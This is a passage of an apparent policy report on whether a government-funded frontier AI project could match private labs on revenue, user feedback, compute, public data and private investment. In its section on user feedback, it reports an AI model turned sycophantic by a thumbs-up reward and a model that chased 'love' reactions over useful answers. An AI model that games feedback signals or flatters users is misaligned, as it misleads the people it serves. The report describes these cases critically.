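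A private lab hired as the contractor would need a good reason to share its best work with a project that might destroy its business. A lab worth more than $1 trillion would want a very large payment, a share of the project or protection from its rivals. Governments would also find it hard to tell whether the lab was keeping its best researchers and methods for its own products. The F-35 program had overruns under Lockheed Martin, one of the world's most experienced military contractors, so governments would need to supervise even an expert company competently.

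If governments contracted the work to Anthropic, they would start with one of the best models in the world. But they would be paying one private lab to outspend the others, so the competition would be among private labs rather than between them and a public project.

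## What would it lose by having no customers?

A public project that sold nothing would lose a growing source of research money and some information about how its models fail. The money is probably the bigger loss, because civil servants, paid testers and the project's own engineers could supply much of the information. Records of AI agents doing commercial work would be harder to replace. In return, the project could use all its chips for research.

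### What the labs earn

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Latest annualized revenue | Almost $50 billion (September) | About $81 billion (October) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Origin of the figures | Unnamed people describing investor presentations | Unaudited figures in a share prospectus |

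Annualized revenue, or run rate, usually means one month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a company growing this fast, it is far above the company's revenue over the past year. Anthropic's run rate at the end of September was $71 billion, but its revenue over the previous 12 months was $35 billion.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that auditors have not checked the interim accounts, but a company can be sued for false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic disclosed the October run rate later, when it set a price range for its shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI publishes no such accounts. The figure for its quarterly revenue comes from one unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10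 billion*, and the figure for its operating loss comes from a report that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarizes.

OpenAI has also given investors two run rates for September: it first indicated nearly $70 billion and later said almost $50 billion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), the higher figure was mainly meant to be directly comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud companies such as Amazon. OpenAI normally leaves such sales out. The gap between the two labs is therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

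### How sales pay for the next model

Anthropic's customers already pay for its research. The company had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that 66% of it, or $10.7 billion, remained after the costs of serving customers, marketing and cloud companies' fees, compared with at least $5.9 billion spent on computing for training, research and internal use. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the end of June the company had used only about $10 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised from investors.

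Revenue also makes investors and suppliers willing to commit money in advance. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, almost all of it on computing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. A full year of revenue at October's pace would cover that and leave about $10 billion for everything else.

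Investors notice when growth slows. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that after the third quarter, investors cut their forecasts for Anthropic's year-end run rate to about $74 billion, a level it had already passed in October. The offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from the $2 trillion under discussion in early October, though the stock market had also fallen in the meantime. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

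A project without customers would lose less than the labs' full revenue, because it would also avoid the cost of serving them. What it would have to replace is

customers' contribution to research = revenue − all costs other than research.

In 2026, OpenAI's customers contribute about zero to its research budget. Its revenue of about $35 billion should cover only its other costs, so investors have to supply the estimated $45 billion for research. A public project that matched OpenAI's research would need the same amount.

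| Lab to keep pace with | Extra public money a year, compared with the lab's own need for outside funds | Share of the nine founders' GDP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | About zero | – |
| OpenAI, 2027 | $42 billion | 0.08% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $20 billion | 0.04% |
| Anthropic, 2028 | Up to $129 billion | 0.25% |

The 2027 figure uses OpenAI's forecast of $105 billion in revenue and assumes research stays at 56 percent of its spending. Anthropic's 2026 figure is the earlier estimate of its research computing, since its operating loss for the first nine months was only $1.3 billion. The 2028 figure assumes Anthropic reaches its revenue target of $190–200 billion, still keeps 66 cents of every dollar, and spends all of that on research.

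That last figure is slightly more than the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost now, but it is a ceiling because prices are falling. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has also cut its prices aggressively. If competition eliminates the labs' margins, a public project will have less to replace.

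### What a lab learns from use

Ratings are the simplest kind of feedback. A user sees two answers to the same question and picks one. The lab collects many such choices and trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *s*. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*_B − *s*_A)).

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent of the time. The lab then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce higher-scoring answers.

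People also leave feedback without meaning to. They rephrase a question, complain that the code doesn't run, or give up. A lab can search its logs for these signs, group similar failures and write new training tasks that cover them.

An agent leaves a much longer record. If a programmer asks one to fix a payment system, the log contains every file the agent opened, every command it ran and every error message it received. It may also show whether the repair passed the company's tests and whether the programmer kept it. A lab can use successful attempts as training examples and failed ones as tests for the next model.

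Finally, customers reveal kinds of misuse that testers did not think of. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming agent to attack about 30 organizations. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company estimates that 5–7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, perhaps including rival labs training on its models' answers. That is $1.7–2.3 billion on nine months' revenue. A project without customers would suffer little of this abuse and so would learn little about it. If it later opened its models to the public, it would first face these attackers when its own system was more capable.

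Labs can't train on everything their customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, and businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue. Most of OpenAI's users do provide data but don't pay for a subscription. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users.

### How much better user data makes a model

Early evidence suggested a very large gain from training on customers' requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 using requests that mostly came from its customers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. People preferred the answers of an adapted model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion. They also strongly preferred models trained on customers' requests to models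 trained on public collections of language tasks. Those collections concentrated on classification and short questions, while most customers wanted help with writing and ideas.

But the customers only supplied the requests, and paid contractors did the rating. The whole exercise used fewer than 100,000 requests, so a public project could do something similar with a modest number of volunteers. For *WildChat* (2024), academics Zhao, Ren and colleagues gathered a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats.

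Studies of live products find smaller improvements, on narrower measures. Cursor, the programming assistant that SpaceX bought, has a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, and it trains the model behind that feature on whether people accept the suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company's own account of this one feature, reports that a new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28 percent more often.

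Feedback in ordinary conversations is less useful. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on users' reactions from WildChat and another public set of logs. The content of the complaints helped models answer short test questions, but not longer, more complex ones. The value of a complaint also depended heavily on how well the user had phrased the original request.

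### When learning from users protects an incumbent

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020) that customer data gives a company a lasting advantage when it adds a lot to the product, keeps adding value as it accumulates, stays relevant, and leads to improvements that rivals cannot easily copy. Data from smart thermostats doesn't give a lasting advantage because a thermostat learns a household's habits within days, so a newcomer catches up almost at once. Data is more of an advantage for driver-assistance systems, which keep improving as they record rare situations on the road.

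*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023) presents a formal model that separates learning across users from learning about one user. When a product learns across users, an incumbent's advantage depends partly on where the learning levels off. If the product stops improving after a million customers, a company with 100 million has no advantage over one with a million. Learning about one user makes it harder for that customer to leave. An assistant that has learned how a law firm works will be more useful to that firm than a slightly better model that has not.

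Ordinary chat looks more like the thermostat. Common requests repeat, and a rival can copy the improvements through distillation. Agents look more like the driver-assistance system, because every company has its own software, which fails in its own ways. A public project could probably do without the chat logs of a billion people, but lacking records of agents at work would put it at a disadvantage.

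Researchers have studied how much user data matters for longer in internet search, and the evidence there is somewhat encouraging for a newcomer. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated that giving Microsoft's Bing access to Google's data on searches and clicks would have a limited effect on Bing's market share.

A large audience does not guarantee a good model either. Meta's assistant had nearly a billion monthly users in April 2025, when Llama 4 disappointed them.

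### What a project could learn without customers

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check needs no users. The program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, this way, without human ratings or worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent during training. The method works less well where no program can check the result, as with legal advice or building design, and people still have to decide which tasks are worth including.

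A lab's own staff are also demanding users. In September 2026, Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the time. A public project with 3,000 staff could produce the same kind of usage record on a similar scale, though mostly in programming and AI research.

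More user feedback can even make a model worse. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

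Meta's researchers ran into a similar problem when they trained a model to earn more "love" reactions from users (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). These reactions rose by 28 percent in a live test, but when the researchers optimized for them more strongly, the model learned to seek them at the expense of useful answers. Paid raters can reward flattery too, but a project that didn't depend on pleasing customers would have less reason to release a model that flatters.

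A public project with no customers couldn't test whether people would pay for its product, and that test is hard to fake. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly during a long period when none of its models led Epoch AI's index. If it judged itself only by benchmarks, the project might not notice that it was building the wrong product.

### The chips it would save

Anthropic's accounts give the best estimate of how a frontier lab divides its computing. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026.

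| Use | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.9 billion | 66% |
| Serving paying customers | At most $2.4 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.6 billion | 7% |

Tom's Hardware worked out this division from the cost categories in the prospectus, since Anthropic does not publish one. A year earlier, paying customers took up to 44 percent. The later share might have been higher if Anthropic had owned more chips, because it could not meet all the demand.

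How OpenAI divided its computing spending in 2024 is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research, so chips no longer needed to serve customers would probably go mostly to experiments too.

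A project with as many chips as Anthropic and no customers could do

8.95 / 5.93 ≈ 1.5

times as much research. If its training run grew by the same factor, the formula for leads gives it about three months. It would also avoid some expensive renting. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts and which it buys when demand outruns supply. Its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.70.

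If a lab can buy more chips, it does better by serving customers. In the first half of the year, Anthropic brought in almost $7 for every dollar it spent on computing for paying customers. It gave up about $3 billion worth of computing to serve paying and free users, and had $10.7 billion left after the cost of sales.

But a public project may have enough money for chips and still be unable to buy them. A training run three times larger than the biggest private one, plus an equal number of chips for experiments, would take about 25 percent of the chips made in 2027. If the project also served customers and divided its computing as Anthropic does, it would need 38 percent. A well-funded project therefore has good reason to put off serving customers during the shortage, but much less reason once new factories open.

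### Finding users without becoming a company

Governments could recover some of the lost feedback or revenue in several ways.

| Remedy | Revenue | Feedback | Risk to the public purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants as users | None, but governments save on subscriptions | Plenty on office work, little on commercial software | Low |
| Licensing the model to companies | Fees | Only what the licensees agree to share | Licensees decide who gets access and at what price |
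| Selling services directly | Potentially billions of dollars | The widest range | Pressure to release early and favor paying customers |

Civil servants are the easiest users to recruit. A million of them making ten requests each would produce 10 million requests per working day, about 0.4 percent of ChatGPT's daily traffic in mid-2025 but far more than Ouyang and colleagues used. But they would mostly ask for help with documents. When 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024, they used it largely for drafting, summarizing and meetings. Governments would also have to decide whether the project could train on confidential requests. The private labs want these users too. In August 2025 OpenAI offered American federal agencies a year of ChatGPT for $1 each.

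Licensing would let the project avoid building a sales force. Anthropic made about half of its 2025 revenue through cloud companies, and Reuters calculates that it pays those companies about 16 percent of the revenue they bring in. On similar terms, a public project would keep about 84 cents of each dollar before its own costs. It could require licensees to report misuse and failed tasks, but the licensees' customers might object. The best-placed licensees would also be Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell competing models.

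A public body can sell a commercial service, as Intelsat did. Its members invested capital, paid to use its satellites and received returns, according to Forethought. Because Intelsat had to charge every country the same, competition in rich countries later lowered prices in poor ones too. A similar rule would suit an AI project that wanted to widen access.

If an AI project adopted Intelsat's rule of voting by use, the countries that bought the most would have the most influence, whatever they used the models for. Intelsat also had its market almost to itself for more than a decade. Without a ban, a public AI project would compete with OpenAI and Anthropic from the first day, and it might earn very little if its model were mediocre.

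If the project sold well, it would face some of the same pressure as the labs. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. A public project that relied on sales for a third of its budget would have a similar reason to hurry. Its members could reduce the pressure by funding research entirely from taxes and using revenue only to pay for the chips that serve customers, so that a six-month pause would not threaten the next model's budget. They would still have to find the money that private labs get from customers.

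## Would government data give it better models?

Government data would probably make a public project's models better at medicine and a few other specialties, but it would add little to the general ability that private labs sell. The labs can also use most of the archives that would be easiest for the project to use. Records that are closed to the labs, such as medical and tax records, would be hard for the project to use too.

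### What governments hold

The table gives an example of each main type of collection. Microdata are records about individual people or companies, as opposed to totals.

| Collection | Example, with rough size and form | What it could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | England: 10 billion coded events for 57 million people | Predicting illness, planning hospital care |
| Tax and statistical microdata | United States: more than 250 million tax returns and forms a year | Economic forecasts, fraud detection |
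| Classified intelligence | Size secret; intercepted messages, images and analysts' reports | Rare languages, recognizing military equipment |
| Nuclear test data | United States: 1,054 tests, with instrument readings and about 10,000 films | Simulating weapons |
| Satellite archives | NASA: more than 100 petabytes of images and measurements | Weather forecasts, crop monitoring |
| Publicly funded experiments | CERN: about one exabyte of particle-detector data | Physics analysis |
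| Legal-deposit libraries, which by law receive a copy of what publishers issue | Norway: 26 billion words of copyrighted books and newspapers | Norwegian language and general knowledge |

The health figures come from NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The library figure comes from *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024).

The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its value for training. Apertus, the Swiss public model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 60 terabytes of text at about four bytes per token. CERN's exabyte of data is almost 17,000 times as large, but learning to predict detector readings would not help a model write software.

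Libraries hold the right kind of material, but little of it by the standards of AI training. Even at two tokens per word, Norway's 26 billion words would be about a third of 1 percent of Apertus's training data. A bigger country's library would have several times as much, but the private labs have already trained on millions of books.

General ability has come from broad text, computer code and tasks that a program can check, and the labs have plenty of all three. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes how large general models overtook smaller ones trained specially on medical literature, without such training themselves. Those tests used medical exam questions, which require knowledge found in textbooks. Restricted data matters more when the answer isn't in any public text, such as which of a hospital's patients came back within a month.

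### How models trained on medical records compare

Researchers often score medical predictions by AUROC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who had the event than for a random one who didn't. A model that guesses at random scores 50 percent.

The strongest result for restricted data comes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 80 billion tokens of its records and 627 billion tokens from the internet. They tested the models on five tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would return within 30 days or an insurer would refuse a claim. Without further training on the tasks, both general and specialized models did badly on four of the five, scoring between 37 and 72 percent. After such training, a specialized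 model with 1 billion weights beat general models up to 70 times its size by 3.6 to 6.8 percent.

The general models in that last comparison had also trained on the tasks, so most of the difference probably comes from the hospital records. The gain is useful but modest. The records belong to a private hospital system, and a private lab could sign a contract with such a system.

Data from a national archive gave a larger advantage, but over a weaker model. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical codes from 5.8 million patients, more than 3 million of them from Taiwan's national health insurance database, and used them to predict 11 diseases one year ahead. With false alarms limited to 1 percent of the people who didn't develop a disease, their largest model caught 41.5 percent of the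 American cases. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a small general model with 3 billion weights, caught 25.1 percent after training on the same task. The researchers didn't test a frontier model.

Such models also take little compute to train. The version with 1 billion weights took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 100,000 times less than Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. A single health ministry could pay for that, so such models are not much of a reason to build a joint frontier project.

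Other evidence suggests that strong general models can perform well without the restricted data. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained one of OpenAI's open-weight models on 6,400 questions drawn from hospital notes. Its score rose from 69.9 to 79.9 percent, while GPT-5, without that training, scored 79.5. The test had 500 questions, so the 0.4-point gap could easily be chance. The labs had also released stronger models than GPT-5 by then. The three researchers work for the company whose software they used.

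*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) includes a similar comparison on adult hospital patients. Cedar, a language-model agent, used no training examples, while the statistical models were fitted to the records of 2,239 patients. Cedar was the best at predicting death within a year. It was slightly worse than the best statistical model at predicting readmission, and clearly worse at predicting death in the hospital. Each test had only 250 patients.

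### Old records as training tasks

The most promising use of government archives may be as a source of tasks for reinforcement learning. Turtel and colleagues cut each patient's notes at a random moment and had one model write questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. The later notes supplied the answers. The model they were training then gave a probability *p*, and its reward was

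ln *p* if the event happened, and ln(1 − *p*) if it did not.

A model that gives an answer 80 percent probability scores −0.22 if the answer is right and −1.61 if it is wrong, so training on this score discourages overconfidence.

They got about ten questions from each hospital admission. English hospitals have about 17 million admissions a year, so the same rate would produce around 170 million questions. The real number would be lower, since many admissions last less than a day and leave few notes. Governments also hold records of court cases, grant applications and tax audits, all with known outcomes.

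Nobody has shown that practice at such predictions improves a model's judgment in general. If it did, governments would have an enormous supply of training material that the labs lack. Turtel and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same kind of question, and they needed only 702 admissions, which a lab could get from one hospital, to bring it level with GPT-5.

### Why the project could not simply use the data

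England has already tried training a model on a whole country's health records. Researchers in London built the model, called Foresight, inside a secure NHS computing system. It was based on Meta's Llama 2, according to *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025). King's College London says both the data and the model remain under strict NHS control.

NHS England paused the project in June 2025. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known about the training. The RCGP (2025) objected that the patient data had been intended for COVID-19 research. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the data protection regulator that NHS England could not show it had met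 its legal obligations.

The dispute is about purpose limitation, a rule in British and EU data protection law. An organization that collects personal data for one purpose generally may not reuse it for an incompatible one. The law makes allowances for scientific research, but a general-purpose model that companies and ministries use would be much harder to justify under them than Foresight. The rule covers data about identifiable people, so removing names may not exempt a medical record if someone could still recognize the patient from a rare disease and a few dates.

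Family doctors in England are also legally responsible for their patients' records, so the government can't count on getting them. In 2026 the British Medical Association urged doctors to withhold patient data during a dispute over their contracts.

Quality is another problem. NHS England calls Foresight's data "broad but shallow", because it lacks doctors' notes, blood tests and scans. The dataset has about 175 events per person over five years, while Sun and colleagues had about 1,600 codes per patient, mostly over a longer period. Many administrative records also show what was billed, which isn't always what was wrong with the patient.

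A model can also reveal its training data. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities spent about $200 on queries and got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data, including people's contact details. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates from the data or adding random noise during training, but adding enough noise to give a strong privacy guarantee usually makes the model worse. If a patient later withdraws consent, the only sure way to remove the record's influence is to retrain the model without it.

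The same problem is more serious with classified data. Governments would have to treat a model trained on secrets as a secret itself and limit it to people with the right clearance. The project would then need a second model for everyone else, trained without the classified data.

### What happens when countries pool their data

Each country that joined would bring its own laws, languages and record systems. Sun and colleagues found that a drug such as paracetamol might have one code in the American records and hundreds of billing codes in the Taiwanese ones. They used a language model and official conversion tables to match the codes.

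Pooling data helped only slightly. When the researchers had little American data, their model caught 40.2 percent of American cases if they added Taiwanese records, and 39.0 percent if they repeated the American data more often instead. Pooling might help more with rare diseases, where no country has many patients.

Moving the data would be difficult too. MacAskill wants half of the project's data centers in the United States, but the EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for sending personal data there, in 2015 and 2020. The project could instead train at each national site and exchange only changes to the weights, though those changes can leak information about the data.

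Intelligence agencies usually share a document on the condition that the recipient asks permission before passing it on. The five English-speaking countries among MacAskill's nine founders have shared intelligence closely since the 1950s, but the other four do not belong to that group. Nuclear data would be even harder to pool. The United States shares weapon designs with Britain under a 1958 treaty, but it would not give them to all nine.

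### Permission to use copyrighted works

A legislature could also help the project by letting it train on copyrighted works while private labs face lawsuits. Some governments have already done part of this:

- In the United States, a law from 1960 prevents copyright owners from stopping the government or its authorized contractors from using their work. They can only claim compensation.
- In the EU, research organizations may copy works they have lawful access to for data mining, even if the owner objects. Companies must respect such objections. A non-profit laboratory like EFAI's might qualify, unless its corporate partners controlled it and got preferential access to the results.
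- Japan lets companies as well as public bodies train on copyrighted works in most circumstances, so the project would gain no advantage there.

The American protection would cover a private lab that worked for the project as a contractor, but only for that work.

Lawsuits over training data have cost the richest labs money but have not stopped them from training models. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement equals roughly one week of its revenue at October 2026's pace. A series of such settlements, or a ruling that training itself was illegal, would hurt the labs far more.

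Norway's national library has tested how much a model improves when it is trained on copyrighted text. The library has digitized almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the country's newspapers. De la Rosa's team trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch, with and without the copyrighted material. The models trained with it scored 6.7 percent higher on average. Adding only newspapers raised scores by 6.4 percent, while adding only fiction lowered them by 1.4 percent.

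When the team started from Mistral's open-weight model instead, the copyrighted text made very little difference. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral's model had already learned from so much text that adding more helped little, or that its training data had included similar works. Either way, exclusive permission to use such text would be worth most to a project training a model from scratch in a small language, and much less to one competing at the frontier in English.

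The experiment also shows that permission to use data can be narrowed later. After seeing the results, some Norwegian rights-holders challenged the terms under which the library had used their newspapers. The library had to remove about a billion words and train new models before it could release any, though the new models performed about as well. Permission to train may also not cover a model's output. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models could reproduce song lyrics.

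### CERN and Mistral

Private labs may gain access even to data that a public body controls completely. On October 15, 2026, CERN and the French lab Mistral signed a statement of intent to build Flare, a model of particle collisions. Reuters, carried by CNA, reports that the deal gives Mistral access to one of the world's largest scientific data sets, and that neither side has disclosed a budget or timetable.

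Mistral may not need much of CERN's exabyte of data. According to CERN, the partners will train the model on billions of simulated collisions. The model would replace a chain of separate programs that turn detector signals into particles, and would not directly improve Mistral's chatbots. Mistral's engineers would still learn from training a large model on an unfamiliar kind of data.

CERN would struggle to keep the advantage for itself or for Mistral. CERN's chief information officer said the results should "be shared". Its main experiments already have a policy of releasing much of their data to the public after several years, and much of the simulation software is free to download, so OpenAI could attempt a similar model without CERN's permission.

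Private labs have benefited greatly from shared public data. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on structures that scientists, mostly with public funding, had worked out over decades. It trained its GraphCast weather model on the archive of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an organization of European governments. In 2023 the company reported that GraphCast had beaten the Centre's own leading forecast on about 90 percent of the measures it tested.

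Closed collections are opening up as well. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Genesis Mission offers AI companies access to government scientific data. From 2029, companies will be able to apply for permits to train on health records in the EU, under the same law as public researchers. None of this lets a company take the data away, but it can still learn how to make its models useful for working with them.

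Governments also depend on companies to handle data they don't want to share. The American firm Palantir runs a data platform for the NHS under a £330 million contract, and The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports that the government chose not to end it early. To get exclusive use of public data, a joint project would have to ask hospitals, weather services and laboratories to give up such partnerships, often before it could offer them anything as good.

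## Would it drive private investment out or draw more in?

A public project would displace the private labs only if investors stopped paying for their training runs. Economists use the term crowding out when public spending reduces private spending on the same activity, and crowding in when public spending increases it. Most studies of publicly funded research find crowding in. But in those studies, governments were mostly paying companies or universities to do research, and were not trying to replace anyone.

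### When a lab would keep training

A lab has reason to build another model as long as the profit it expects, adjusted for delay and risk, exceeds the cost of building it:

*q* × (*R* − *F* − *C*) / (1 + *r*) > *K*

*R* is a lab's yearly revenue if its model is as good as the best available. A lab with a weaker model keeps only a share *q* of that revenue. *F* is the cost of marketing and cloud companies' fees, and *C* is the cost of serving customers. The model costs *K* to develop, and investors want a yearly return of *r*.

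Anthropic's accounts suggest realistic values. In the first half of 2026, it had about $10.7 billion left after serving customers, fees and marketing, but still made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Research and administration therefore cost about $11.4 billion, a rate of about $23 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If costs took the same shares of revenue as in the first half, fees and marketing would take $13 billion and serving customers $10 billion, leaving $45 billion. If investors want a 20 percent annual return, that $45 billion is worth $37.5 billion a year earlier, when the lab decides whether to build the model.

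Now suppose a public model is six months ahead, and each month of lag costs the lab 5 percent of its remaining sales. The lab keeps 0.95⁶, or 73.5 percent, of them:

0.735 × $45 billion / 1.2 ≈ $28 billion, against a cost of $23 billion.

The lab would still build the model. The table changes one part of this case at a time, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| Change | Expected profit | Cost | Worth building? |
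|---|---|---|---|
| None (lag of six months) | 28 | 23 | Yes |
| Lag of three months | 32 | 23 | Yes |
| Lag of 12 months | 20 | 23 | No |
| Public model forces prices down 10% | 24 | 23 | Barely |
| Public model forces prices down 25% | 19 | 23 | No |
| Prices fall 25% and use doubles | 38 | 23 | Yes |
| Chips cost 25% more | 26 | 26 | Breaks even |
| Chips cost 25% less | 29 | 20 | Yes |

If prices don't change, this lab stops once it is about 9.5 months behind. A public training run three times larger than the biggest private one would give the project a lead of about 8 months, which is not quite enough to stop the lab. A run ten times larger would stop it, if the project really got a 17-month lead.

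The 5 percent is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If each month of lag cost 3 percent of sales, the lab would continue until it was 16 months behind. At 10 percent, it would stop before it was five months behind.

Anthropic's revenue still grew about 45 percent in the third quarter, when thezvi thought its models had fallen behind in practical quality. That was down from almost 150 percent in the second quarter, so Anthropic may have lost some customers while a booming market kept its total revenue rising. Sales could also drop suddenly, because five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

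Existing contracts would keep a trailing lab going for longer. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of its large computing deals by value. If the lab in the example had to pay for its research chips anyway, building another model would add only about $11 billion to its costs. It would then keep training until it was about two years behind, unless it could rent out the chips for what it paid.

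Investors may also fund a model that loses money in the hope that the next one will lead, as OpenAI's investors do now. Alphabet and Meta have another reason to continue, since they use their models to improve search and advertising. A public project might therefore have to make several generations of models unprofitable before private labs gave up.

### What a free public model would do to prices

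A public project would hurt private profits most by publishing its model's weights. Any company with enough servers could then run the model, and competition would push the price toward the cost of running it. Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If a free model were as good as Anthropic's and cost the same to run, other companies could charge far less than Anthropic does and still make money.

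A private lab could then charge extra only for being better. Suppose a programming task is worth $10 to a customer if a private model does it and $8 if the public model does, because the public model makes more mistakes. Hosts charge $1 to run the public model, so the customer gains $7 by using it. If the private lab charges more than $3, the customer will switch. If the public model improves until its work is worth $9.50, the lab can charge at most $1.50. Once the public model is better, the lab has to charge less than $1, which may not cover its running costs.

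Free models have not eliminated private profits so far. Anthropic earned that margin even though customers could already use open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. Either customers will pay a lot for a few months of extra capability, or they are paying for other things, such as technical support and tools that fit their existing software. A free model as capable as the best private ones would remove the first reason to pay.

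Lower prices would also increase use. In the example, a 25 percent price cut leaves the lab better off if customers use the model twice as much. But while chips are scarce, a lab might not be able to serve that many requests, so an early price cut would reduce its profits more than a later one.

The private labs could also build on the free model. A lab that did so would earn less per request, but its next model would cost less to build. If the adapted version were better than the original, the lab would be at the frontier again, and taxpayers would have paid for much of the model's development.

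Companies that build products on models would gain more clearly. A firm that sells software to hospitals, for example, would no longer have to pay a private lab for every request, and might hire more programmers with the savings. Free release could reduce investment in training general models while increasing investment in applying them. That would be a good result for a government that mainly wants AI to be widely available.

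### Competition for researchers and chips

Public spending can also crowd out private work by making it more expensive. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists cannot grow quickly, so part of any increase in government funding raises their pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found significant pay increases in American survey data, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely related to defense.

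When government funding raises researchers' wages, companies that get none of the money have to pay the higher wages too, and can afford less research. Goolsbee estimates that studies ignoring this effect may overstate the benefits of research policy by 30 to 50 percent.

People who have trained frontier models are also hard to replace quickly. A project that hired 1,000 researchers within a year or two would have to take many of them from private labs, and the labs' remaining staff could demand raises. But salaries are a smaller share of the cost than in most research. Based on its third-quarter staff costs, a 20 percent raise would cost Anthropic roughly $1.4 billion a year. A 25 percent increase in chip prices would cost the lab in the example $5.5 billion, $3 billion of it for research and the rest for serving customers.

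Higher chip prices would therefore do more to push private labs out than higher researcher salaries would. The effect could reverse later if a large public order led to new chip factories and the project bought fewer chips once its cluster was complete. Private labs could then buy the extra chips cheaply.

### How public work can attract private money

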